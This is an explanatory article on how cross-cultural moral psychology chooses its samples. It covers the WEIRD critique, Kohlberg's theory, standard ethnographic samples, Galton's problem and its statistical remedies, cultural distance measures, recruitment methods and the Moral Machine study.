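# Sampling Populations in Cross-Cultural Moral Psychology and the WEIRD Problem

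## The WEIRD problem in research on morality

Moral psychology studies how people judge conduct right or wrong and what motivates them to act on those judgements. Cross-cultural moral psychology compares these judgements across societies. Much of its work responds to the criticism that most published psychological research on human morality has studied people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The WEIRD problem is that a pattern found among these people may hold everywhere or almost nowhere else, and more data from the same people cannot show which.

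Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development is a good example of the WEIRD problem. Snarey and Samuelson (2021), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, describe Kohlberg as the founding figure most often associated with moral psychology. Crain (1985) reports in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg's core sample consisted of 72 boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. Kohlberg interviewed them about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasoning into six stages across three levels. At the pre-conventional level, children judge an act by its physical consequences and by the pleasure or pain it brings. At the conventional level, people judge by an external standard, such as maintaining the group's social order. Some people go on to a post-conventional level, where they reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. Kohlberg later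 interviewed other American children, and he claimed that the theory held for people everywhere.

In 1985 Snarey pooled studies from 27 countries. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) report in *The weirdest people in the world?* that post-conventional reasoning, the highest level in Kohlberg's model of moral development, appeared in all the Western urban samples and in none of the small-scale societies. Lack of schooling explains at most part of the gap: faculty members at Kuwait University scored below the usual norms for Western adults, and the older ones scored no higher than the younger ones. Kohlberg had treated the end point of moral development in one country as universal. Henrich and colleagues equate post-conventional principles with the moral code behind most Western constitutions. Someone who settles a dispute by working out what kin owe one another will score lower than a Chicago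 student who appeals to rights, even though they may be reasoning just as hard.

Parts of Kohlberg's theory do hold across cultures. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded from the available data that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. A teaching text, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, likewise reports that people seem to pass through the stages in the same order, though at different rates. Only research in other populations could show that the order of development found in the Chicago boys generalizes fairly well but the endpoint generalizes poorly.

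A *sample* is the set of people a researcher studied, and the *target population* is the people or societies the claim is about. In Kohlberg's study, the sample was 72 boys and the target population was humankind. A *moral code* is the set of rules and ideals by which members of a society judge conduct right or wrong. A *small-scale society* is a community of foragers, herders or small farmers in which most people know one another and kinship organizes much of life. A *descriptive claim* concerns what people value, and a *normative claim* concerns what they ought to value. Kohlberg's theory can be read as the descriptive claim that some adults come to reason from abstract principles, or as the normative claim that this is the better way to reason. Snarey's evidence from 27 countries counts against a universal version of the descriptive claim but does not bear on the normative one.

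### Complaints before 2010

Psychologists had worried about their samples for decades. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's Weird Problems*, trace the complaint to 1946, when the methodologist McNemar wrote that the science of human behavior was largely a science of college sophomores. Twenty years later, Smart called the male college student the "white rat" of human experimentation. Yet in one leading social psychology journal, the share of studies using college students rose from 20% in 1949 to 49% in 1959. Across four such journals, it reached 61% in 1969 and 70% in 1979.

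These complaints had little effect, partly because they were mostly about what could be wrong in principle. As Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs point out, there was little hard evidence that studying students gave a distorted picture of humanity.

In a 2008 paper, the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett examined the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Arnett found that 68% of the samples came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel), which hold about 12% of the world's population. 99% of first authors worked at Western universities. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. According to Henrich and colleagues, an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study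 as a random person from outside the West.

### Narrow samples and unusual people

In the 2010 paper that gave the problem its name, Henrich and colleagues make two claims. The first is that the behavioral sciences draw their samples from a very narrow slice of humanity. The second is that the people in this slice are often unusual, falling at or near the end of the range when researchers compare many populations. A narrow sample need not do much harm, since a researcher might reasonably generalize from one group to the species given either good evidence that people vary little in the matter at hand or a sample from near the middle of the human range. With their second claim, Henrich and colleagues dispute that either condition is met.

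Arnett's count is the main evidence for the claim that psychology research is narrow. The authors add that American work received 70% of all citations in psychology, compared with 37% in chemistry, though chemists have far less reason to expect their subject matter to vary by country.

Some of the evidence that WEIRD people are unusual comes from visual perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Researchers in the 1960s measured the effect in 16 societies by lengthening one line until people saw the two as equal. American undergraduates needed a line about a fifth longer, the most of any group, while San foragers of the Kalahari barely experienced the illusion. Since even judgments of a line's length can vary this much, guesses about which mental processes are universal deserve little trust when they are made without cross-cultural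 data.

Experiments with money come closer to morality. In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, receives a sum and offers part of it to an anonymous second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share; otherwise both get nothing. In industrialized societies, proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and responders often refuse offers below about 30%, even though a purely selfish responder would take any offer above zero. By the mid-1990s, researchers were reading such results as signs of an evolved, universal sense of fairness. Two linked projects then took this game and similar ones to 23 small-scale societies. In some of the smallest, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them.

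In the Dictator Game, the second player cannot refuse the offer, so fear of refusal does not affect how much the first player gives. Among 15 populations, American adults gave the most on average, nearly twice as much as the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, or the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia. Henrich and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a psychology based only on data from Tsimane villages. Its theorists would have had no generous offers to explain, and researchers elsewhere would have objected at once that the Tsimane do not represent everyone. By these measures, the Tsimane are about as representative as Americans, but they fall at the opposite end of the range.

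A third set of experiments used a common fund. Each player can pay in, the experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, and players can then pay to have money taken from one another. Students in Zurich punished free-riders, people who share in the fund without contributing, and this kept cooperation going. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter repeated the game with undergraduates in a range of industrialized countries. In about half of their samples, many players also punished people who had contributed *more* than the punisher had, which wiped out the gain in cooperation. American, British and Australian students behaved like those in Zurich, but so did the Chinese students, so the results did not divide cleanly between Western and non-Western samples.

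The paper's discussion of moral reasoning relies on a distinction between three ethics by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues. The ethic of autonomy concerns justice, rights and harm. The ethic of community concerns the duties that come with a person's role. The ethic of divinity forbids people to degrade what is holy in them, so food or sex may be a moral matter even when nobody gets hurt. The usual Western research subjects rely chiefly on autonomy, while many non-Western adults and Western religious conservatives use a wider range. Within the United States, college-educated people reason almost exclusively in terms of autonomy, while people without a college education also appeal to community and divinity.

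The claim that WEIRD populations are often unusual is less secure than the claim that research samples are narrow, which can be checked by counting. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan based the first claim on the comparative studies available in 2010, in fields they chose because psychologists had assumed universality there. This makes it hard to estimate how often WEIRD populations are unusual. Many of the studies compared only two populations, which, as they acknowledge, cannot show which of the two is unusual. They found no systematic research comparing Americans with other Westerners. They also list traits that varied little, including the willingness to punish free-riders, which did not differ between the student samples after adjustment for age, sex and social background.

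Later findings on morality are similarly mixed. *Beyond WEIRD* (Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich, 2020) describes a very large online study of trolley problems, in which a person must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In every country, people were less willing to use the victim as a means than to let the victim die as a side effect, but their overall willingness to sacrifice the victim differed greatly between countries. The participants had sought out moral dilemmas on the internet and could read one of ten languages, so they do not represent any country's population well. Societies also differ in how much weight they give to a wrongdoer's intentions, and some small-scale societies give them very little.

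### The counts since 2010

The paper became famous, but the samples changed little. A repeat of Arnett's count for 2014 to 2018 found that 62% of samples came from the United States, down from 68%, with European countries making up most of the difference. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, examined the 26 original studies that *Psychological Science*, a leading general journal, published in the first three months of 2023. Only 9% of their 69 samples were non-Western, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. That is about six samples, too few to detect a small rise or fall, but enough to rule out a large improvement.

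The newest count, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,293 samples from studies published between 2021 and 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society. Western countries supplied 67.6% of the samples and the rest of the world 18.6%; another 13.1% had no stated country. The Western share is about 78% if one excludes the samples with no stated country and a handful of large existing datasets. That is lower than Arnett's 96%, but the difference is not good evidence of a trend, because the two counts cover different journals and define the West differently, with Petrutiu and colleagues excluding Eastern Europe.

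Estimates of the WEIRD share of samples can depend on how those of unknown origin are counted, which is worth checking before using a figure. For *Psychological Science* in 2017, Apicella and colleagues give a WEIRD share of roughly 95%, while Petrutiu and colleagues cite the same survey but give "over 70%". One in four of the journal's studies that year gave no information about the population, which probably explains most of the difference.

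The non-Western samples are also unevenly distributed. Asia accounts for more than half of them in the British journals, and Africa for 1.2% of all samples. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* analysed almost 1.5 million abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects, and found that Confucian cultures dominate the research done outside WEIRD countries. Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies are almost absent.

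### What the label means, and what it leaves out

Henrich and his co-authors meant "WEIRD" as a reminder to researchers, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three warnings they attached to it. First, the label does not divide humanity in two. Sorting societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is like sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins, which would group cobras with ticks. Second, the label does not define a single scale on which every society can be placed. Third, it is not a theory. The five adjectives make a memorable word, but nobody proposed them as the five causes of psychological differences. In the 2010 paper, Henrich and his co-authors took no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes, and they expected a full accounting to find many similarities between peoples.

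Researchers have ignored all three warnings. Some debate which countries "count as" WEIRD, and others score countries on each letter of the acronym and add up the scores. The original presentation may have contributed to this. It moves from small-scale societies to industrialized ones, then to the West, to Americans and finally to American students, and a reader could easily mistake this order for a ranking, even though the authors call it a rhetorical device. A study cannot use one non-Western site to represent the whole non-Western world, because two populations that both differ from Americans may differ even more from each other.

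The anthropologists Clancy and Davis argued in 2019 that the WEIRD label erases people of other identities who live in WEIRD societies, and that whiteness, which the acronym omits, is what most strongly unites the research and the researchers. They also said that the label makes everyone else seem exotic. Apicella and colleagues reply that the pun was meant to make Westerners seem strange instead, and that the 2010 paper discussed variation among American social classes and ethnic communities. That seems a fair answer on exoticism, but the critics have the stronger case on race and class, at least in practice. Petrutiu and colleagues found that studies reported participants' gender for about 95% of samples, but race for only 36.7% and socio-economic status for 26.5%.

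Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that psychology's theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD, as well as its participants. Its theorists look for explanations inside the individual and assume that findings should hold for all humans. Its experiments resemble school tests, in which a researcher sets problems and a dutiful participant solves them. Kohlberg's interviews arguably fit that description, and if so, adding more boys from more countries would have widened the sample without changing the test-like method. The researchers who write the questions have also changed little. In the British count, 82% of first authors worked at Western institutions.

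Commentators disagree somewhat about the remedy. Most want more researchers from other societies, and some add that a researcher of any background can learn to find questions in ethnography, the written accounts of people who have lived or worked in a society. A standard set of questions can miss some of a society's values. In Iran, Atari, Graham and Dehghani found a group of values called *qeirat*, roughly honor, centered on guarding female kin, partners, family and country. The widely used Moral Foundations Questionnaire does not cover it.

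## Choosing which societies to study

For a psychologist who wants to look beyond American students, the choice of societies depends on the claim being tested. One well-chosen village may be enough to refute the claim that everybody judges in a certain way. Estimating how common a judgement is requires many societies, and explaining why it is common in some places and rare in others requires societies that differ in the supposed cause.

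The word "universal" also has several meanings. Norenzayan and Heine (2005) distinguish four levels in *Psychological Universals*. An accessibility universal is a way of thinking that exists in every society, serves the same purpose in each, and comes to mind about equally readily. A functional universal exists everywhere and serves the same purpose, but people in some societies rely on it much more than people in others. An existential universal is available to people everywhere, but they may use it for different purposes or hardly use it at all. A nonuniversal, such as the ability to calculate by picturing an abacus, is missing from some societies.

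Evidence against a strong claim of universality may not rule out a weaker one. Some small-scale societies give a wrongdoer's intentions very little weight, so judging by intention is not an accessibility universal. It could still be a functional universal if people there sometimes excuse a harm because it was accidental. Students everywhere paid to punish free-riders in the common-fund experiments, but if those who also punished generous players had a different purpose, paying to punish may be only an existential universal. Researchers should state in advance which level they are testing, because finding a behavior in every society sampled is compatible with any of these three levels.

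A trait found everywhere is not necessarily innate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Universals* defines a universal as a trait found in all known human populations, and includes the use of fire as an example. Universals can reflect shared psychological capacities, but they may also arise because societies faced the same conditions or arrived separately at the same solution.

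### People, societies and the species

"Humans think stealing is wrong" could be a claim about all living people, about all societies, or about the species over its history. Each is a different target population and requires a different sample.

If the claim is about living people, each person should count once. A random sample of 10,000 people from the whole world would include about 1,800 from India, but would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of including anyone from a particular group of 1,000 foragers. The sample would almost certainly leave the foragers out, which is acceptable for a survey that aims to describe living people.

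If a claim is about societies, each society should count once, so a society of a thousand foragers counts as much as India. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know the range of moral codes human groups can live by, since a code that only a small group follows is still one that people can live by. Counting societies and counting people can give very different answers. Suppose that 90 of 100 societies forbid a practice, but the ten that allow it contain half of all people. Most societies then forbid the practice, but it would be a mistake to say that most people live in a society that forbids it.

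Counting societies also requires a rule for where one society stops and the next begins. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, whose records now form *Carneiro's global dataset of cultural traits in ethnographic and historical societies*, counted each political unit that was not a permanent part of a larger one. By that rule, an independent band of foragers and an empire each count as one society. A researcher who instead divides countries by language or religion will get more societies from India, and perhaps a different majority view among societies, even from the same individual opinions.

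Claims about humans throughout their history are the hardest to sample for. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most societies in human history had no money, schools, police or courts, and children grew up among institutions built on family and clan. A survey of modern nations, however large, therefore misses most of the conditions in which people have lived. Recent foragers come closer, but their conditions also differ from those of earlier foragers. Many trade with farmers or live under states, and farming peoples have pushed many of them off better land. Studying them can show that a moral code is possible without farming or government, but how common that code was 20,000 years ago is largely guesswork.

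### Ways of choosing

Most researchers go where they have colleagues or where participants are easy to recruit. In *Go WILD, Not WEIRD*, Newson, Buhrmester and colleagues (2020) counted the studies that six leading psychology journals published in 2016 and 2018. About 92% came from Europe and English-speaking countries, while Latin America and Africa each supplied less than 1%. In four journals that publish the cognitive science of religion, a field in which anthropologists do much of the work, the Western share was 67% and Africa's was 7%. The religion journals contributed only 96 articles, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the societies researchers find convenient to study depend on who works in the field.

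Adding countries to a study helps less than one might expect when the sites are chosen for convenience, because foreign collaborators tend to recruit their own students, who resemble one another in schooling and wealth. Many Labs 2, a large replication project with participants from 36 countries, had this weakness. A convenience sample can still refute a universal claim, because a genuine counterexample counts however researchers found it, but it cannot show how common the exceptions are.

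A cheap alternative is to compare two contrasting societies. If people in two very different places judge alike, that is fairly good evidence that the judgement generalizes. A difference is much harder to interpret. Suppose American students excuse accidental harm more readily than farmers in a remote village. The two groups differ in schooling, wealth, religion, language and family life, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors explain the difference in judgement.

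Norenzayan and Heine recommend adding a third society that shares one of the candidate causes with the first and the rest with the second. In the example, the third group could be university students from the farmers' own country. Schooling is an unlikely explanation if these students answer like the farmers, and a serious candidate if they answer like the Americans. The faculty members at Kuwait University served as the third group for Kohlberg's theory, and their results showed that schooling could not explain the whole gap. A third society can rule out an explanation that two would leave open, but it rarely settles which cause is responsible, because it may differ from the others in several ways, as Kuwait does from Chicago.

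Researchers can go further and choose societies to test a theory. One theory is that intentions count for less where people depend heavily on their kin, because a whole family answers for what one member does. To test it, researchers need societies that range from weak to strong kinship but are otherwise as similar as possible. They should select on the proposed cause, not on the moral judgement they want to explain. Someone who picks two strong-kinship societies because their members ignore intentions has built the conclusion into the sample. When a theory predicts that people everywhere will judge alike, the best test is in the societies most likely to prove it wrong.

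Carneiro made a special effort to include unusual societies, such as the Warao of South America, who had an unexpected cult of priests and temples, and the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of North America, who developed an elaborate culture without farming. Such a sample is good for finding the limits of human variation, but it makes unusual traits look more common than they are.

To estimate how common a trait is, a researcher needs a *probability sample*, in which every member of a defined list has a known chance of being drawn. No complete list of human societies exists, so researchers usually use the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of societies that anthropologists have described. According to *D-PLACE*, an online collection that includes it, the Atlas covers 1,291 societies, with an emphasis on North America and Africa. It describes 69% of them as they were between 1900 and 1950 and only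 2% as they were after 1950. A random draw from the Atlas therefore represents preindustrial societies that somebody visited and wrote about. For questions about hunter-gatherers, *D-PLACE* also includes a list of 339 such societies compiled by the archaeologist Lewis Binford.

### The standard samples of cultures

Until the late 1960s, most researchers who compared societies through ethnography chose their own samples. These overlapped so little that researchers could seldom relate one scholar's data on warfare to another's on marriage. In *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, Murdock and White (1969) proposed a common list of 186 societies so that each study would add to the data available for the next.

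Murdock and White began with more than 1,250 societies. Murdock had grouped neighbouring societies with very similar cultures into clusters, and the clusters into 200 "sampling provinces" whose members probably shared some history. The two planned to take one society from each province. They dropped Ancient Egypt and Tasmania because the sources did not allow a precise date and place, split two other provinces in half, and left out fourteen that too closely resembled another, which left 186 societies. Within a province they usually took the society with the best ethnography, but sometimes chose one with an unusual language, economy or political system.

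They also tied each society to a date and a place, usually the community where the main ethnographer had worked. The data describe the !Kung of southern Africa as of 1950, the Aztecs as of 1520 and the Babylonians as of 1750 BC. Customs recorded in different villages or a century apart may never have existed together, so a correlation between them could be meaningless. But this precision also means that the data for each society describe one local group. Murdock and Morrow (1970), in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, warn that what is true of the chosen community may not be true of a large and varied people such as the Chinese or the Russians.

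Murdock and White designed the sample to be varied. It has between 28 and 34 societies from each of six world regions. Of the 186 societies, 45 lived by gathering, hunting or fishing, and 79 had no state. But Murdock and White preferred early dates, to limit the effects of contact with Europeans, and for the same reason they excluded the main colonial powers of Europe, among them the English, French, Germans and Spaniards. They included the Irish, Basques, Russians and Romans. They describe the result as primarily a sample of preindustrial societies. It has few of the industrial societies that psychology journals mostly cover, so a moral rule found in all 186 societies would still need to be tested in industrial ones.

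The Human Relations Area Files, an organization at Yale that indexes ethnographies by subject, offers a smaller list of 60 societies known as its Probability Sample. According to White (1990), in *Sampling and Samples*, its makers divided the world into 60 areas, kept only the best-described cultures in each, and drew one of those at random. The random draw protects against a researcher's preferences, but the sample still excludes cultures that were too poorly described to make the list. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse later used this sample to study cooperation and morality.

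White argues that neither list works as a true probability sample for statistical estimation. Calculating the margin of error requires knowing how much the societies within an area differ from one another. A single society per area gives no information about that, so the variation has to be estimated from other assumptions. White still prefers the standard lists to a new random sample for each study, which the anthropologist Keith Otterbein had recommended. A simple random sample would include many similar societies from regions such as Bantu-speaking Africa, and coding them all would add little. Otterbein's approach makes more sense for a subject like warfare, which many ethnographers barely covered, because a fixed list would leave too many gaps in the data.

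### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented evidence from several hundred peoples that certain customs of marriage and descent tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of these peoples had developed their customs independently. *Galton's problem* is that societies that share ancestors or neighbours are not independent cases, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Tonga and Tuvalu lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart in the Pacific, but their people speak related languages and inherited many customs from the same Polynesian settlers, so a custom found in both may have arisen only once.

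A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose a study covers *n* societies in equal clusters of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between societies in the same cluster. The effective number of independent societies is then

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

A sample of 50 societies in five clusters of ten, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5, provides as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 9, independent societies. If half of the sample has some moral rule, a researcher who treats all 50 societies as independent will report a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, when the correct margin is about 33 points.

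Adding more societies from the same clusters hardly helps, but spreading the same number over more clusters does:

| Design, with a within-cluster correlation of 0.5 | Societies studied | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 clusters of 10 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 5 clusters of 20 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 10 clusters of 5 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 50 clusters of 1 | 50 | 50 |

The effective number of independent societies also limits what a study can show about universals. Suppose a study samples 60 independent societies at random and finds a certain rule in all of them. If 5% of all societies lacked the rule, this result would still occur about one time in twenty, so the study cannot confidently exclude exceptions at that rate. If the 60 societies are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, then by the same standard about 14% of all societies could lack the rule.

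The formula applies to estimates of how common a trait is. For a correlation between two traits, the loss of information depends on how strongly both traits cluster. With a within-cluster correlation of 0.5 for each trait, the divisor is roughly 1 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.25, so the 50 societies provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. If either trait were scattered at random across the clusters, the loss would largely disappear.

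Galton's problem matters most when researchers try to explain a pattern. If the world had 100 societies and 90 of them had a rule, the 90% figure would be correct even if all 90 had inherited the rule from the same ancestors. But the shared ancestry would undermine the inference that each society discovered the rule for itself, perhaps because human nature or the demands of group life favoured it.

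#### Spacing cases apart

The oldest remedy is to choose societies far enough apart that they share little history. The standard samples therefore take one society from each area, but Murdock and White found that this spacing was not enough. They arranged their 186 societies in a single line that zigzagged across the map, placing each society next to its closest neighbours in geography and culture. They then compared pairs at growing intervals along the line for language, economy, political organization and rules of descent. Overall similarity fell to about the level of chance only when societies were nine places apart. A sample free of visible historical influence would therefore contain only about 20 of the 186, which Murdock and White considered too few for reliable correlations.

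Shared history does not always make a relationship look stronger. In the full sample, the correlation between farming and political organization above the village level was 0.46. In a note added in 2002, White reported that the average in the spaced-out subsamples was slightly higher, at 0.53. Neighbours resembled each other on both traits, but the two traits had apparently not spread together. White still advised reducing the assumed sample size, because even an accurate correlation will look more certain than it is when the cases are not independent.

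#### Modelling descent and proximity

Newer methods keep all the societies and include the connections between them in the statistical model. Biologists already do this with family trees when they compare species, because related species such as lions and tigers are not independent evidence. For human societies, researchers usually use a tree of languages. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give a pair of languages a high score if they split recently and a low one if they split long ago. To score a pair of countries, they average these scores over the languages spoken in the two countries, weighted by the share of people who speak each. The model uses the country scores to set how much resemblance to expect, so similarities between closely related countries count as weaker evidence.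 A similar term lets the expected resemblance fall with geographic distance, at a rate estimated from the data.

Claessens and colleagues tested this approach against the usual shortcuts on simulated data for 236 nations. They generated pairs of variables that had no effect on each other but clustered by geography or ancestry, and recorded how often each method gave a false positive. A sound method should do so about 5% of the time.

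| Method | False positives, strong clustering by geography | False positives, strong clustering by ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude | above 50% | little change |
| Continent | 35% | little change |
| Language family | above 50% | 32% |
| Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% | little change |
| Model of geographic distance | 23% | still above chance |
| Model of language ancestry | still above chance | no excess |

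Comparing countries only within the same continent or language family fails because the countries inside each group are still related to different degrees. Portugal is closer to Spain than to Finland, for example, but all three are grouped under "Europe". Averaging the predictor over a 2,000 km radius worked well for geography but often missed real relationships of moderate size. In each situation, models that used both distance and language did about as well as the better of the models that used only one. They are therefore the safest default, though they still produced too many false positives when geographic clustering was strong. Claessens has written a tutorial for fitting them in the free statistics program R.

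### Findings that weakened

Few researchers use any of these controls. Claessens and colleagues reviewed the 50 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and the 50 most-cited of cultural values. Only 8% of the articles on values contained at least one analysis that tried to control for connections between nations, compared with 42% of those on development. About 1% of the individual analyses of values tried to control for these connections. Newer articles were no more likely to include such an analysis than older ones. Yet nations' values do cluster, and shared ancestry explained roughly half of the variation between nations in how traditional or secular people's values were, and about 80% of the variation in how far people put survival before self-expression.

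After reproducing the original results, they reanalysed 12 published correlations, six on development and six on values. Most of the correlations shrank, some by as much as half. For six of the 12, the range of plausible correlations now included zero, so they no longer provided clear evidence of a relationship. Four of these were development findings, where the change was due to geography, and two were findings on values, where it was due to ancestry.

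Earlier reanalyses support the same conclusion. One working paper repeated 25 analyses that traced modern national outcomes to historical conditions, and found that controlling for geography weakened more than half of the relationships. Another study re-examined the idea that countries with more infectious disease develop different political institutions and attitudes, and many of the reported relationships did not hold up.

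These results are a reason to doubt any correlation across nations that lacks such controls, but they do not refute the particular theories. Claessens and colleagues tested only the first, simplest correlation in most of the papers, which often included more careful analyses later on. Some of the correlations came from only 28 nations, so once the model allowed for fewer independent cases, the range of plausible values was almost certain to be wide. Such a range can include both zero and fairly large correlations.

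A later paper, *Non-Independence of Nations*, cautions against using one remedy for every case. It distinguishes Galton's problem from the more general problem of confounding, in which a third factor affects both variables. If colonial rule shaped both a country's laws and its moral attitudes, a direct measure of colonial rule is a better control than geographic distance. A researcher should first write down how the societies might have come to resemble each other and then choose the control that fits.

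### Measuring cultural distance

Geography and language are indirect guides to how much two populations differ in their values. In *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) measure the difference directly from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks samples of adults in many countries similar questions. Their measure, *cultural distance*, is a number for how much two populations' answers to the same questions differ. The method comes from population genetics, where the fixation index measures how much of a species' genetic variation lies between its populations. They treat each question as a gene and each possible answer as a variant of that gene.

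Suppose that 80% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% agree in another, and give the two countries equal weight. In the combined population, 60% agree. The chance that two people drawn at random from it give different answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. For two people from the first country the chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, and for two from the second it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. The average within countries is therefore 0.40. The distance is the share of the total disagreement that disappears when people are compared only with their compatriots:

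(0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48 ≈ 0.17.

About a sixth of the disagreement lies between the two countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. A distance of 0 would mean that the same share agreed in both countries, and a distance of 1 would mean that everyone agreed in one and nobody did in the other. The measure is more sensitive near the extremes. If 100% and 60% agreed, the gap would still be 40 points, but the distance would be 0.25 because one country would have no internal disagreement. The full measure combines these results across many questions.

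Muthukrishna and colleagues published distances from the United States and from China, and their online tool compares any two countries in the survey. For planning a study, these distances are more useful than asking whether a country is WEIRD. A researcher with money for four sites can check whether a proposed set covers a range of values or whether three of the four are close to the one already studied. The distances between the new sites also need checking, because several neighbouring countries may all be far from the United States but close to one another, which raises Galton's problem again.

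Claessens and colleagues suggest that cultural distance could also replace language in models of how nations resemble each other. This would need some care in research on morality. If the outcome is an attitude to divorce and the distance measure includes questions about divorce, controlling for distance will partly remove the differences researchers want to explain.

The measure is limited by the survey behind it. It cannot be calculated for societies that the World Values Survey does not cover, and it is of little use for studying small-scale societies, whose members are too few to affect a national sample. Researchers can learn almost nothing about the Hadza from Tanzania's distance from the United States. The survey's designers also chose questions they thought important, so two countries could look close because the survey omits the values on which they differ. The measure also counts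 every difference in answers as a cultural difference, even if it comes from a poor translation or a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

A single cultural distance figure for each country also leaves out differences within the country. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared regions within countries and found the United States relatively homogeneous, so an American researcher may underestimate how much the choice of region matters elsewhere. People with more formal education also tend to give answers closer to American ones. If a study recruits at the university in the capital of a country culturally far from the United States, its participants could be much closer to Americans than the published distance implies.

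## Choosing the people and correcting an unbalanced sample

After choosing the societies, a researcher still has to decide whom to recruit in each. This choice matters because students tend to resemble one another across countries. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that more than 700 million adults have never been to school. A researcher who recruits only at universities will miss all of them, however many countries the study includes.

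### Ways of recruiting people

| Method | Cost | Reach | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pools | Very low | Anywhere with a university and a willing colleague | Young, highly schooled, often well off |
| Online panels | Moderate to high | Many countries, with gaps | Internet users who answer many surveys |
| Volunteers on a public website | High to build, then very little per person | Possibly millions of people | Young, educated people who like the topic |
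| National probability surveys | High | The adults of a whole country | People who refuse, or whom the sampling list omits |
| Whole-village recruitment | High per person | One community at a time, including people who cannot read | Little within the village, but the village may be unusual |

Online panels are lists of people whom a company pays to answer surveys. A company may call its sample "nationally representative" when it matches the census only on age and gender, so the sample could still contain too many rich, secular or urban people. Awad also warns that panel members often take several surveys in a row, and one survey can affect their answers to the next. Using the same company in every country helps, since differences between two companies' panels could otherwise look like differences between cultures. Where English is a second language, an English questionnaire mostly reaches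 educated and fairly Westernized people.

A national probability survey is the best way to find out what share of a country's adults hold a particular view. Interview time is expensive, though, so these surveys suit a few short questions better than a long experiment.

In whole-village recruitment, researchers list every adult in a community and invite all of them or a random selection. Ensminger and Henrich report in *Experimenting with Social Norms* that using real money raised participation enough to give them representative samples and discouraged the cheap talk that hypothetical questions invite. Participation can exceed 95% even in very remote places. But 300 adults from one village are still only one case when the claim is about villages in general, for the same reason that ten neighbouring societies do not count as ten independent ones.

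Researchers can also combine volunteer samples with representative ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Awad and others asked who should get a ventilator when there are too few. They surveyed website volunteers from 20 countries and nationally representative panels in four countries. If the two kinds of sample agree where both are available, there is some reason to trust the volunteers' answers in the other countries.

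### The Moral Machine

The largest study of moral judgement relied on volunteers. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should kill. It opened in June 2016 and spread widely on social media. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

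A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Each group has between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that include babies, doctors, criminals and pets. One dilemma is entirely random. The other 12 test six contrasts, twice each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high social status against low. Each dilemma also varies three other things at random: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The site can generate about 26 million different dilemmas, far more than an ordinary survey could cover, so the researchers built a game that people would want to share. At the end, visitors see how their choices compare with everyone else's.

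Random variation lets the researchers estimate each of the nine preferences separately. They compare how often visitors spared characters with and without an attribute, averaging over everything else in the scene. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

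#### Three groups of countries

Awad and his co-authors compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, describing each by its nine preferences. A clustering program then joined the most similar countries step by step, producing three large clusters.

| Cluster | Main members | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Closer to the middle on several preferences |
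| Eastern | East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, fit people and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

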